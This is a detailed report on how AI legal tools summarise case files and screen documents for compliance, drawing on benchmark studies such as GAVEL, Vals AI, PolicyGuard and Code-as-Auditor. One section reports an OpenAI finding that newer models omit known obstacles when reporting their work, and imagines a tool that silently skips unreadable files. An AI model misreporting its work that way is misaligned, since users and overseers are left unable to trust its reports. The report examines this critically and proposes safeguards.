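Suppose the litigator with the 300-page deposition now uploads the rest of the file on the late delivery, including the exhibits, the supply agreement, two amendments and three years of email. Most products process such a file in roughly the same stages.

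The software first turns every document into plain text. A Word file already contains its text, but a scanned page is a picture, and the software has to recognise the letters in it. Recognition works well on clean print and less well on handwriting, stamps and poor photocopies. It can also lose meaning conveyed by the layout. A table of delivery dates may come out as a run of dates with no column headings, so nobody can tell the promised dates from the actual ones. A clause that the parties crossed out by hand may come out as if it still applied. Some products also give the model an image of each page, which helps, but images take up room in the context window.

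The text then has to fit into that window. The deposition fits easily, but three years of email may not. The crudest solution is to cut the text. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), a study of how well models summarise lawsuits, did this when a case was too long for one of the models, removing text from the end of each document. That was reasonable for comparing models, but the end of a document is often a bad place to cut, because a court order tends to close with what the judge has ordered and a contract with its schedules.

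Many products instead use retrieval, which searches the file for passages that resemble the query. This works much better for a question such as "What did the witness know about the late delivery?" than for a request to summarise the file, because no passage resembles "the important points". Even with a precise question, the search may miss an email in which the witness wrote that "the Rotterdam thing has slipped again".

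Another method is to split the file into chunks and have the model take notes on each in turn. In the version Dou and colleagues tested, the model processed 16,000-token chunks in date order and added facts to a running list. The model processes every page, but never two distant pages together. If the first amendment moves the delivery date to 1 March and the second moves it to 1 May, the list may end up with both dates or only the earlier one. The researchers found that wrong entries tended to stay on the list.

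In newer systems, the model selects which documents to open. Dou and colleagues built an agent with six tools for listing, searching and reading documents and for keeping notes. Running the agent, one model used keyword-style searches in at least 69% of its steps, while another mostly read documents. So a vendor that switches models may change which facts its product misses, even if nothing else changes.

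The model then drafts the summary. Reducing an 80,000-word transcript to 1,000 words means leaving out nearly everything, and what the draft should keep depends on why the lawyer wants it. A summary for a dispute about lateness should draw on different pages from one for an attack on the witness's honesty. A model that isn't told the purpose can only keep what usually matters.

Drafting a summary may also be more complicated than it looks. A single request to Harvey's assistant could involve 30 to 1,500 calls to various models, according to a benchmark report quoted in LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025).

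Some of those calls may be used to review the draft. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a loop in which a model marks a summary for clarity, accuracy and coverage, explains the marks, and rewrites the summary until the marks are high enough or it reaches a set number of attempts. The largest gains, on the worst summaries, were 39% in coverage and 33% in factual accuracy. People preferred the rewritten version in 89% of cases. The longest documents in the study were about a third of the length of the litigator's transcript. A second pass still seems worth having, although it cannot restore a page that the software never passed to the model.

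Finally, the product links its statements to sources. It may have the model cite a page as it writes, or search the documents afterwards for a passage that resembles each sentence. A passage found afterwards may not be where the sentence came from. CoCounsel puts its explanation in the main text and exact quotations from the source in footnotes, according to Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025), a page of test results. Links like these do not help a reader find what the summary left out.

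### Three kinds of error

If the litigator's summary states that the supplier warned the witness on 3 March, and no document in the file mentions a warning, the error is a fabrication. If it states that the witness knew of the delay in February, and cites page 112 of the transcript, where he says only that he received a weekly report that month, the error is misgrounding. The page is real and on the right subject, but it does not support the statement. If the summary leaves out the witness's admission on page 260 that he told nobody about the delay for three weeks, the error is an omission, and it could matter more than the other two together.

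Fabrication gets the most attention, largely because lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT made up. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call this the simplest failure and propose a broader test, legal warrant. A source warrants a legal claim only if it exists, supports the claim, applies to the jurisdiction and the facts, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal force the tool attributes to it.

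The main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. A tool could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A lawyer who looked up only the cited rule would find the 30-day limit and might not check further.

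Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight kinds of failure. Their "existence" failure corresponds to fabrication and their "attribution" failure to misgrounding. Some of the others carry over from legal research to summaries of a client's documents. One is misstating the status of a source, as when a tool reports an allegation in a complaint as a finding by the court. Another is using an outdated source, as when a tool takes the delivery date from the original agreement even though an amendment has changed it. Both mistakes would come with a link to a real page containing the allegation or date, which makes them harder to spot than an invented warning letter.

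The paper gives little evidence of how common these problems are. The researchers tried out their categories on 18 answers they wrote by hand, three for each of six prompts designed to cause trouble. These examples show that an answer can cite a real and relevant source and still be unwarranted, but the researchers tested no actual product. For research tools, the Stanford-led test by Magesh and colleagues is better evidence that misgrounding happens in practice.

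Omission is not among the eight failures, although Taranukhin and Shwartz fault a tool that refuses a question it could have answered in part. Their method checks whether the source supports each claim in an answer, so it cannot detect a missing fact. Testing for omissions requires a separate list of what the summary should contain.

### Twelve models and a hundred lawsuits

Dou and colleagues had such a list for each of 100 lawsuits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a US website, publishes court documents alongside summaries that legal experts write under strict guidelines. Each summary takes an expert one to four hours. The researchers chose 20 cases at each of five lengths, from about 32,000 tokens (24,000 words) to about 512,000 tokens (384,000 words). The litigator's transcript would fall near the middle of that range. Most of the cases began in 2025, so the experts' summaries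 were less likely to be in the models' training data.

Twelve models then summarised the cases. Six were commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and six were open models that anyone can download. The instructions defined 26 items that a good summary should cover where they apply, such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement.

Another model scored each summary by extracting the entries for each item from both the summary and the expert's version, then comparing them. A partial match on an item with a single answer, such as the judge's name, earned half the credit of a full match. The expert's entries counted as the correct answers for both precision and recall.

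Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best overall, with 66.6% precision and 55.3% recall. It left out nearly half of what the experts had included, even though it had the checklist.

A true fact in the tool's summary also lowers precision if the expert chose to leave it out, so the precision figure does not mean that a third of the tool's statements were false. Suppose the expert's summary of a case contains 40 facts, the tool's contains 33, and 22 appear in both. The tool's precision is then 22 out of 33, or two thirds, even if the other 11 facts are true.

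- Precision is 22 of 33, or 67%.
- Recall is 22 of 40, or 55%.

The tool's summary makes 33 statements, 11 of which are not in the expert's summary. If a lawyer found nine of those 11 in the court documents, only two of the 33 statements, or 6%, would be unsupported. The scoring compared the summaries with each other, not with the court documents, so the rate of false statements could be anywhere from close to zero to close to a third.

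The expert's summary also has 18 facts that the tool's lacks. Even if all 11 of the tool's extra facts were false, omissions would still be the more common problem. Some of the 18 omissions may not be serious, since another expert might have left those facts out. But Dou and colleagues are right that these models were more likely to omit facts than to invent them. For ten of the 12 models, precision was about ten percentage points or more above recall. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model that had the highest recall, at 59.3%.

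Longer cases made the omissions worse.

| Length of case (tokens) | Expert's summary (words) | Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary (words) | Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 470 | 405 | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| 64,000 | 745 | 426 | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| 128,000 | 745 | 475 | 57.6% | 63.8% |
| 256,000 | 1,126 | 515 | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| 512,000 | 1,339 | 560 | 47.9% | 50.7% |

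Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision rose slightly over the same range, from 63.4% to 68.1%, so a lawyer who checked only the statements in its summaries would have found it no worse on the longest cases than on the shortest.

Recall fell partly because the models did not write enough. The experts wrote nearly three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only about 40% more about the longest than the shortest. A user can ask for a longer summary, but it will not always contain more facts. GPT-5 wrote 960 words on the shortest cases, twice as many as the experts, and its recall was still only 62.6%.

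A larger context window helps less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4 was limited to 200,000 tokens, so it received about two-fifths of the text in the longest cases. Its recall on them was 41.9%, only six points below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could process the full text. The models differ in other ways, but the remaining three-fifths of the text seems to have improved Gemini's recall only a little.

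The models did best on single facts and worst on settlements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. Its three lowest scores, all for details of settlements, were 0.12, 0.11 and zero. A settlement usually appears only near the end of a case file, while the parties' names recur throughout. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the exact settlement scores mean little. But the weakness matters because a client who asks about an old case will probably want to know how it ended.

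Working through the documents in chunks recovered much of what the summaries had missed. Compared with the summaries of the five leading commercial models, recall rose by an average of 28 points across nine groups of items, and by 37 points for settlements. Part of this gain must come from the format, because a list of extracted facts can be as long as it needs to be.

This gain came with more wrong entries. A separate comparison of ways to extract facts gave each method a single score combining precision and recall. The best chunk-by-chunk method scored 38.8, the agent that chose what to read scored 43.5, and GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 when given the whole file and asked about one item at a time. The agent did much worse when it had to look for all 26 items at once, so running a separate search for each kind of fact, as some vendors do, probably helps.

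For many legal purposes the long list is still the better starting point, because wrong entries are easier to catch than missing ones. The researchers suggest extracting the checklist first and writing the summary from it, though they did not test this.

The scores are approximate. When people picked out the checklist entries from the same expert summary, their agreement with each other scored only 84 out of 100, and the scoring models agreed with people less than that. A good summary in different words would therefore lose some marks. All the cases were American civil rights suits, about a third of them over the powers of the president or state governors, and leases might give quite different results.

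The models' summaries differed most from the experts' on facts outside the 26-item checklist. About three-quarters of the experts' summaries included such facts, nearly seven each on average, for example that the case had closed. On these facts the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 17 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7. The models added facts outside the checklist too, but seldom the ones the experts had chosen. A lawyer who wants particular facts included should therefore name them in the request.

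### A test that the lawyers lost

Eleven months before GAVEL appeared, Vals AI, a US company that measures the performance of AI systems, compared four legal products with a group of lawyers on seven tasks. Every product beat the lawyers on summarisation, which looks like the opposite of GAVEL's result.

Law firms including Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips, along with four that stayed anonymous, helped create more than 500 samples of real legal work. The lawyers who took part came from Cognia, a company that firms can hire to do legal work. They received the tasks as ordinary client requests and did not know they were part of a study. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), an automated system marked all the answers against model answers, with no indication of whether a lawyer or an AI tool had written each one. The vendors chose which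 tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew its product from this part of the study.

CoCounsel did best at summarising. Vals AI gives these scores for the four tasks it entered:

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Average across products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 89.6% | 80.2% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
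| Writing a chronology | 80.2% | 78.0% | 76.3% |

The 27-point gap on summarisation is far too large to be due to chance, as the margins of error were under four points on each side. Across the whole study, the products were six to 80 times faster than the lawyers.

The lawyers scored 80% on chronologies but, oddly, only 50% on summaries. A request for a chronology or for particular data largely settles what belongs in the answer, whereas the writer of a summary has to choose what to include. A lawyer who chose different points from those in the model answer would presumably lose marks, even if a client would have been happy with either version. Some of the 27 points may therefore reflect disagreement about what matters rather than carelessness.

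Both results can be true, mainly because the studies use human work differently. In GAVEL, the expert's summary is the answer key, so no tool can beat it. Vals AI marked both people and products against a separate reference answer, and neither came close to full marks. A second expert summarising the GAVEL cases would also have scored below 100, perhaps well below. Another difference is that the Clearinghouse's writers follow detailed guidelines and can spend half a day on one case, while Cognia's lawyers thought they were doing a routine job for a client.

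The GAVEL cases were probably also harder. One contained 14 documents, together about as long as five novels. Vals AI singles out the extraction of 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements as a complex exercise, which suggests that its usual tasks were smaller. CoCounsel scored 61.7% on that exercise, compared with 73.2% for data extraction overall, so its performance also fell when the work involved several documents.

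GAVEL scores precision and recall separately, while Vals AI reports the share of its marking criteria that an answer met. A Vals AI score of 77.2% could therefore describe a summary that omits a good deal but invents nothing, or one that covers more but gets some of it wrong, and the two would need very different checking. Both studies at least compared facts or criteria, whereas many older automatic scores count the words two summaries share. Nguyen and colleagues found that such scores had a weak or even negative correlation with human judgement, so a buyer can ignore a vendor that quotes one.

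Vals AI tested finished products, while GAVEL tested models that had to summarise a whole case in one go. A product that splits the work on a large file into smaller jobs may avoid some of the omissions that GAVEL found, but it may also make search errors that a model given the whole file would not.

Whether a firm should try an AI tool depends largely on who would otherwise write the summary. The Vals result is a good reason to try one if the firm would send a modest set of documents to an outside provider. GAVEL is more relevant when an experienced lawyer would spend four hours on the case file, and the models it tested would have been a poor replacement for that lawyer.

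### Newer models and missing files

Those models are now old. The newest commercial model in GAVEL was GPT-5, and the products in the Vals study ran on models available by February 2025. Newer models are much more capable and have almost certainly improved on these scores, so a recall of 55% is not a reliable figure for a product on sale in December 2026.

Context windows have also grown, which reduces one cause of lost text. Nine of GAVEL's 12 models could not take in the longest cases whole, but GPT-6 Astra's context window would easily hold any of them. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a large enough window and still left out half of the experts' facts, which is a reason to test a newer model on long files rather than rely on the size of its window.

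Newer models can also get worse in some respects. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI found in its safety report that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

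OpenAI did not test legal summaries, so its results give no error rate for them, but the same behaviour would be especially damaging there. Suppose the litigator uploads 60 documents and the tool cannot open four of them, including the second amendment. The model summarises the other 56 and does not mention that any are missing. The summary gives the delivery date as 1 March, as stated in the first amendment, and links to the correct page. A lawyer could follow every link, find nothing wrong, and still advise the client that a delivery in April was late, when the second amendment had moved the date to 1 May.

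A human assistant would normally mention the four files, and the lawyer would ask the client for new copies. If a summary omits the warning, the lawyer cannot tell whether the tool found nothing about a later date or never had the document that contained it.

OpenAI has substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions, which suggests that fairly simple measures can help. A legal vendor that builds on the same models will presumably have to write its own instructions and check that they work, and a firm using the product cannot easily tell whether the vendor has done so.

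Instructions to the model cannot fix the loss of text before it reaches the model. If the software reads a scanned amendment as a blank page or cuts off the last third of an email chain, the model may have no sign that anything is missing. A more reliable safeguard is for the software to list every file it received, how many pages it turned into text and how much of that text it gave the model. This is ordinary record-keeping and does not depend on the model to report its own problems.

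Benchmarks can discourage vendors from building tools that disclose gaps. The Vals report praised Vincent AI, a product of the legal research company vLex, for declining to answer when it did not have enough data. But as LawNext notes, those refusals also lowered its scores. A vendor that wants a higher score therefore has a reason to make its product answer anyway. If the tool cannot read four of a lawyer's documents, the lawyer would be better served by a summary that names those documents at the start.

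## Compliance screening: how it works and what it misses

A screening tool gets clearer instructions than a summarising tool, because someone has already written down what to look for. Each check also ends in a flag or a pass, so the results are easier to mark as right or wrong. But most checks end in a pass, and a firm that bought the tool to save reading time will not read the documents that passed.

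### Four kinds of check

Law firms and compliance teams mainly screen four kinds of material.

| Material | Rules | Example of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The company's playbook | The agreement sets confidentiality duties of seven years, and the playbook allows three |
| Privacy policies | Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The policy does not say how long the company keeps personal data |
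| Internal files | The organisation's own policies | A loan application lacks a financial analysis that the bank requires |
| Names of clients and payees | Government sanctions lists | A new client's name resembles that of a listed person |

A company's lawyers can waive a rule in its own playbook when the deal is worth it, but they cannot waive sanctions rules. Banks and other regulated firms must by law check every customer, and failures have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of how well software matches sanctions records.

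### Matching words and names

The oldest method is to search for words. To apply the playbook's three-year limit, a program could look for a number followed by "years" in any clause about confidential information, and flag anything above three. It would catch the seven-year term but, because it relies on finding a number, would miss a clause that keeps the duty in force until the information becomes public, which may never happen.

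Programs like this are cheap, give the same answer every time and make errors that a person can trace. They also tend to be right about what they find but miss a lot. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six specialised tools with two general models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. One tool, PoliGraph, uses patterns and a fixed vocabulary to list what data each policy covers, who collects it and why. Its precision was 98%, the best of any system on that task, but its recall was only 51%. GPT-5.2 with a detailed prompt reached 92% precision and 85% recall.

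Sanctions screening uses a looser method called fuzzy matching. The software first tidies both names, for example by removing punctuation and changing "Ltd" to "Limited". It then scores their similarity from 0 to 100, often based on how many letters it would have to add, delete or change to turn one name into the other. If the score is above a threshold, such as 85, the software raises an alert, and an analyst compares dates of birth and other details.

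Suppose the list includes Havin Bank Limited. A program that only counts letter differences would rate "Haven Bank Limited" (one letter changed) a closer match than "Havin Bank Ltd" (four letters missing), even though the second is almost certainly the same bank and the first could be a different one. Expanding abbreviations fixes this case but can cause errors with other names, since "St." may stand for "Street" or "Saint".

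Language models match names and addresses to sanctions lists much better than fuzzy matching does. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, started with 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists. It paired each with an exact copy, a plausible variant, a near miss and an unrelated entry, making 2,756 pairs. Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. Four smaller models found just as many matches and cut false alarms by 80%.

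When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold, fuzzy matching produced fewer false alarms but missed many more true matches. The language models' results hardly changed, because nearly all their scores were close to 0 or 100. This makes the models easier to set up, but it also means a cautious compliance team can't catch many more matches just by lowering the threshold.

The larger models took about three minutes to compare 400 pairs, and the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore used fuzzy matching for the easy cases, with scores below 45 or above 98, and a language model for the rest. This combination took 45% less time than the models alone and was just as accurate. The delay matters to a bank that screens payments as they happen, though not to a law firm that takes on ten clients a day.

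The Federal Reserve study left out people's names because the lists contain so many ways of spelling foreign names in Roman letters. Spelling variations are a serious weakness of fuzzy matching. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, built a test from 7,103 entries on the UK and EU lists and 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom were listed people under various spellings. Fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a search based on a language model's numerical representation of each name raised this to 74%.

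Three open language models then reviewed the alerts under a written policy and wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people who had triggered one. For the Turkish spellings, the initial search missed far more people than the models did. A bank that used a much better model to review its alerts could still miss nearly a third of these customers, because they never trigger an alert.

The models saved a great deal of work. A simple rule that compared dates of birth sent 24 innocent customers per 1,000 to a senior investigator, whereas the models sent between one and 17. But the rule was safer, because it missed no listed person who had triggered an alert once 21 invented customers with faulty birth dates were excluded. Huyut's planned analysis included those 21, which is why the models seemed to miss about as many listed people as the rule did.

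Some of the models' mistakes were basic. One treated small date discrepancies as proof of a different person, although the policy prohibited this. Another often cleared alerts even after finding that both the name and date fitted. Huyut suggests using ordinary code to compare the dates and the model only for the names, which seems right, since comparing two dates does not require a language model.

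Models can also use information that fuzzy matching ignores. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares this to friends working out which Stephen they are talking about from his school or a former girlfriend. This should help distinguish two people with the same name, provided the client's file contains more than a name and a date of birth.

### Training a classifier on labelled clauses

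Like the tools that law firms were helping to train in 2020, a classifier learns from labelled clauses instead of following a list of words. It scores each clause in a new contract for each clause type it has learned. CUAD, a widely used public collection, contains 510 contracts in which lawyers labelled 13,101 clauses under 41 headings, such as exclusivity and governing law, according to *MExAS* (2026).

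A classifier trained on enough confidentiality clauses can recognise one even if it never mentions years. But a person or another program still has to decide whether the duty of confidentiality lasts too long. If the company adds a rule on a type of clause that the classifier has not learned, someone has to label examples of that type.

Classifiers also do badly when the wording differs too much from their training examples. Aryal and colleagues tested AutoCompliance, a classifier from 2021 that checks privacy policies against Article 13 of the GDPR, which lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Its precision was 59% and its recall 40%, compared with 89% and 100% for GPT-5.2 with a short prompt. In one policy, the company promised to verify people's identity before giving them access to their data. The classifier missed the right of access this implied, which the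 language models detected.

Ten policies are too few to show that GPT-5.2 would miss nothing on the next hundred, and a newer classifier might have done better. Still, the gap is large, and it is hard to see why a firm would now pay lawyers to label clauses when a model can do the task from a short description. The main reason to keep a classifier is cost. Aryal and colleagues spent about $350 on the language models for their experiments, while the older tools ran on a laptop with no charge per document. The difference would matter to a regulator checking every app in a store, but much less to a company reviewing 40 supplier agreements.

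### Asking a language model directly

The simplest way to screen a document with a language model is to give it the rule and the whole document and ask whether the document complies. A lawyer can change the rule by editing a sentence. How well this works seems to depend heavily on the model and on how clear the rule is.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested this method by checking five real non-disclosure agreements against 95 rules from a company's playbook, a total of 475 decisions. The company's legal team had confirmed the correct answers, about 64 of which were breaches. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 31% precision and 68% recall, which works out at roughly 90 false alarms and 18 missed breaches.

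The model made the right decision 76% of the time. A tool that passed every clause would have been right 86.5% of the time, so accuracy is again a poor guide. Malik and colleagues also told the model to reason step by step or to set out its argument as a lawyer would, but neither instruction helped.

The model's answers also varied when the same question was repeated. The researchers asked every question ten times, with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible, and it was right all ten times on only 69% of the decisions. A lawyer who runs the same agreement through such a tool twice could get different flags.

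In another study, direct prompting had the opposite fault and missed most compliance failures. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, checked 45 of a company's documents against 240 compliance questions, such as whether staff had clear roles in a security incident. GPT-4 was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it found at most 30% of the failures. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 55%. For many of the failures it missed, GPT-4 had answered that there was no evidence either way.

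So a buyer can't know in advance whether a language model will be too strict or too lenient. The results probably differ partly because Malik's team allowed only two answers, while Roman's allowed a third. All these models are old, and current ones would almost certainly do better.

Finding a breach also seems to be harder than confirming compliance. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a test of open models on non-disclosure agreements, Google's Gemma-4 26B had 78% precision and 87% recall when an agreement supported a statement. When the agreement contradicted the statement, precision fell to 29% and recall to 47%. A demonstration on well-drafted contracts, which should pass nearly every check, could therefore make a tool look much better than it is.

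A more precise rule can greatly reduce false alarms. Aryal and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find contradictions in the ten privacy policies. With a short prompt, it reported 44, of which four were real. When the researchers defined what counted as a contradiction, it reported 19, of which five were real. In a similar test with the short prompt, a model wrongly flagged WhatsApp's policy as contradictory for naming an Irish company as the service provider in Europe and an American one as the contact for privacy questions.

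A single run can also miss a lot. Across two models and two prompts, the researchers confirmed 18 different contradictions, 15 of which turned up in only one of the four combinations. PolicyLint, the specialised tool for this task, reported five contradictions, all of them wrong. The researchers checked only what the systems reported, so nobody knows how many real contradictions all of the systems missed.

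### Checking one rule at a time

A long policy is easier to apply when it is broken into separate rules. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, used Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, to do this with the lending policy of the Austrian bank Erste Bank. The policy has 90 numbered paragraphs, many of which concern internal procedures rather than the contents of an application. The model picked out the paragraphs that an application could satisfy or break and rewrote each as a rule with a summary, any conditions and exceptions, and an example.

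A mistake in extracting the rules matters more than a mistake on one application, since a tool will never check a rule it failed to extract. Voboril therefore ran the extraction five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and all 16 rules that an expert considered critical appeared every time. Four less important rules appeared in only some runs.

The model then checked 11 real applications against 36 rules, one rule at a time, giving 396 results. It marked 290 as passes, 41 as policy exceptions (departures that the bank may allow but must record), 38 as breaches, 25 as missing information and two as needing a person's judgement. The 106 results that were not passes come to nearly ten per application for someone to review, though several rules sometimes flagged the same problem.

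Bank staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the model flagged 11. One of the two misses is debatable, because the model identified the exception but marked the rule as passed on the grounds that the application had already declared it. The other was a real mistake. The new loan lacked covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping a financial ratio above a set level), but the application listed some from an earlier loan, and the model could not match them to the right loan.

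The tool also found exceptions that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral. This is encouraging, but 11 out of 13 is not its true recall, because the count leaves out any exception that both the staff and the model missed. Voboril also did not calculate its precision. She reviewed selected findings with an expert and found that the model tended to flag too much, which she considers better than flagging too little.

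### Letting written rules decide

In a hybrid system, the language model does not decide whether a document complies. It answers small factual questions about the text, and ordinary code combines the answers according to a written rule. Malik and colleagues built PolicyGuard this way. One of its rules concerns agreements that treat anything said aloud as confidential, which can leave the recipient unsure what it has to protect. Part of the check works like this:

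- The software finds the clauses that define confidential information.
- The model answers whether the definition covers information disclosed orally, and quotes its evidence.
- The model answers whether the agreement requires somebody to confirm such information in writing.
- The code flags the agreement if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

On the same 475 decisions, PolicyGuard's average precision was 68%, more than double the plain prompt's, and its average recall was 81%, 13 percentage points higher than the plain prompt's. False alarms fell from about 90 to about 20, and missed breaches from about 18 to 10 or 11. Its answers were also much more stable, with 97% of decisions the same in all ten runs.

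About half of this improvement came from clearer rules rather than the code. Before building the questions, the system rewrites each playbook entry to state exactly what would break it. Adding these rewritten rules to an ordinary prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 84%, while the full system reached 93%. This may be the study's most useful finding for a small firm that can't build a hybrid system, because the firm could still get about half of the gain by writing a better playbook.

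A better model can also close much of the gap. On 40 of the rules and four of the agreements, PolicyGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general tool for working with documents, was right 76% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 85% with the stronger Opus 4.6. That nine-point gain counts against Malik and colleagues' conclusion that the design matters more than the model. The design does seem to help, though, since PolicyGuard did even better with GPT-4.1, the study's main model.

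The hybrid also lets lawyers find and repair mistakes. One question in PolicyGuard was whether the agreement required marking "at the time of disclosure". The playbook set no such time limit, so the model could answer no for an agreement that did require marking. The team edited only that question in the rule. With a plain prompt, nobody can be sure which words caused a wrong answer, and editing the prompt may change other answers.

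Hybrids can also catch conditions that a model overlooks when it judges everything at once. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. In June 2020 an agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 outside companies. The law requires organisations to publish details of such outsourcing so that people can check them at any time, but the agency did not publish them until October 2021. A language model found the disclosure and concluded that the agency had complied, although people had been unable to check the details for 16 months.

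This false pass is dangerous because the explanation is nearly right. The disclosure exists, the date is correct and the model cites the relevant article. A lawyer who looked up the evidence would find it, and would catch the error only by remembering to ask whether October 2021 was soon enough.

Code-as-Auditor checks that every time. GPT-5 first translates each article of the law into code that states when the article applies and what it requires. For each case, the system splits every condition into who must act, what they must do, when and where. A language model answers each part with yes, no or no evidence, and the code uses these answers to determine whether there was a violation. In the Korean case, the system checked whether the agency had disclosed the details in June 2020. The answer was no, so it reported a violation.

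Kim and colleagues tested the system on three laws, using 406 real decisions by the Korean regulator for one of them. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions, and they compared the system's results with those of the same model given a direct prompt. The precision figures below are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall in one number).

| Law | Direct prompt, precision | Direct prompt, recall | Code-as-Auditor, precision | Code-as-Auditor, recall |
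|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 30% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| GDPR | 31% | 73% | 52% | 75% |
| Korean privacy law | 18% | 88% | 42% | 80% |

The hybrid was far better than the plain prompt at avoiding false alarms, but it missed more violations on two of the three laws, so a team that cares only about misses would not automatically choose it. The plain prompt caught so many violations largely because it flagged so much, and few compliance teams could work with a tool that is wrong four times out of five.

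The improvement over a strong model is also much smaller. On two other legal tasks, one on US telemarketing rules and one on tax law, Code-as-Auditor was right 92% and 83% of the time, compared with 91% and 79% for GPT-5 alone. A firm that already uses a leading model would gain little accuracy on average. But GPT-5 made mistakes about timing. In one case, a company told people about a data breach soon after its investigation ended. GPT-5 accepted this, but the duty to tell them "without delay" had begun four months earlier, when the police reported the breach.

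A hybrid system's accuracy depends on its rules. Code-as-Auditor checks and corrects its own code for up to ten rounds, and further rounds made the results worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this process shows the code is well formed, but not that it means the same as the statute. If the code misstates an exception, the system will make the same mistake in every case and give a clear explanation each time. A lawyer should therefore read the rules before anyone relies on them.

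### When the document is silent

Many compliance failures are omissions, such as the lack of a notice or of a clause that the playbook requires. Designers of screening tools therefore have to decide how the tool should treat a document that doesn't address a requirement, and they have made quite different choices.

Code-as-Auditor does not report a violation when it has no evidence, in line with the usual burden of proof. Roman and colleagues counted "no evidence" as a failure, reasoning that a company that complies will normally have documents to show it. With this rule, their system found 85% of failures with 72% precision, meaning that 28 of every 100 flags were wrong. Voboril's tool reports missing information separately, and most of those results came from rules that referred to documents it could not open.

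Models may also fill a gap in a contract without flagging it. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested three models on 58 scenarios under each of ten contracts. When a contract had no clause covering the scenario, the models' typical mistake was to answer that the contract denied the claim. Only 49% of the 580 questions were answered correctly by all three models.

The separate category seems best for most legal work. "This agreement has no clause on data breaches" and "the software could not open Schedule 4" call for different responses, and neither should appear as a pass. A buyer can check in a few minutes how a tool reports a missing clause by deleting a required clause from an old contract and screening it again.

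### Twenty bad contracts among 9,330

The studies above involve small numbers of documents. At a larger scale, even a good tool raises many false alarms and misses some breaches. Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts, 200 of which contain a term that its policy forbids. A tool finds 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the clean contracts.

- It correctly flags 180 of the 200 bad contracts.
- It wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 clean ones.
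- It therefore flags 670 contracts, of which 27% are bad.
- It clears 9,330 contracts, of which 20 are bad.

Most of the flags are wrong, even though the tool correctly clears 95% of the clean contracts, because there are so many more clean ones. If only 20 of the 10,000 contracts contained the term, the same tool would flag 517 contracts, and only 18 of those flags, or 3%, would be right. If half of the contracts contained it, 95% of the flags would be right. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use unless the buyer knows how common breaches were in the test. In Allen and Hatfield's study, half of the pairs were true matches, a far higher share than a bank would find among its normal customers.

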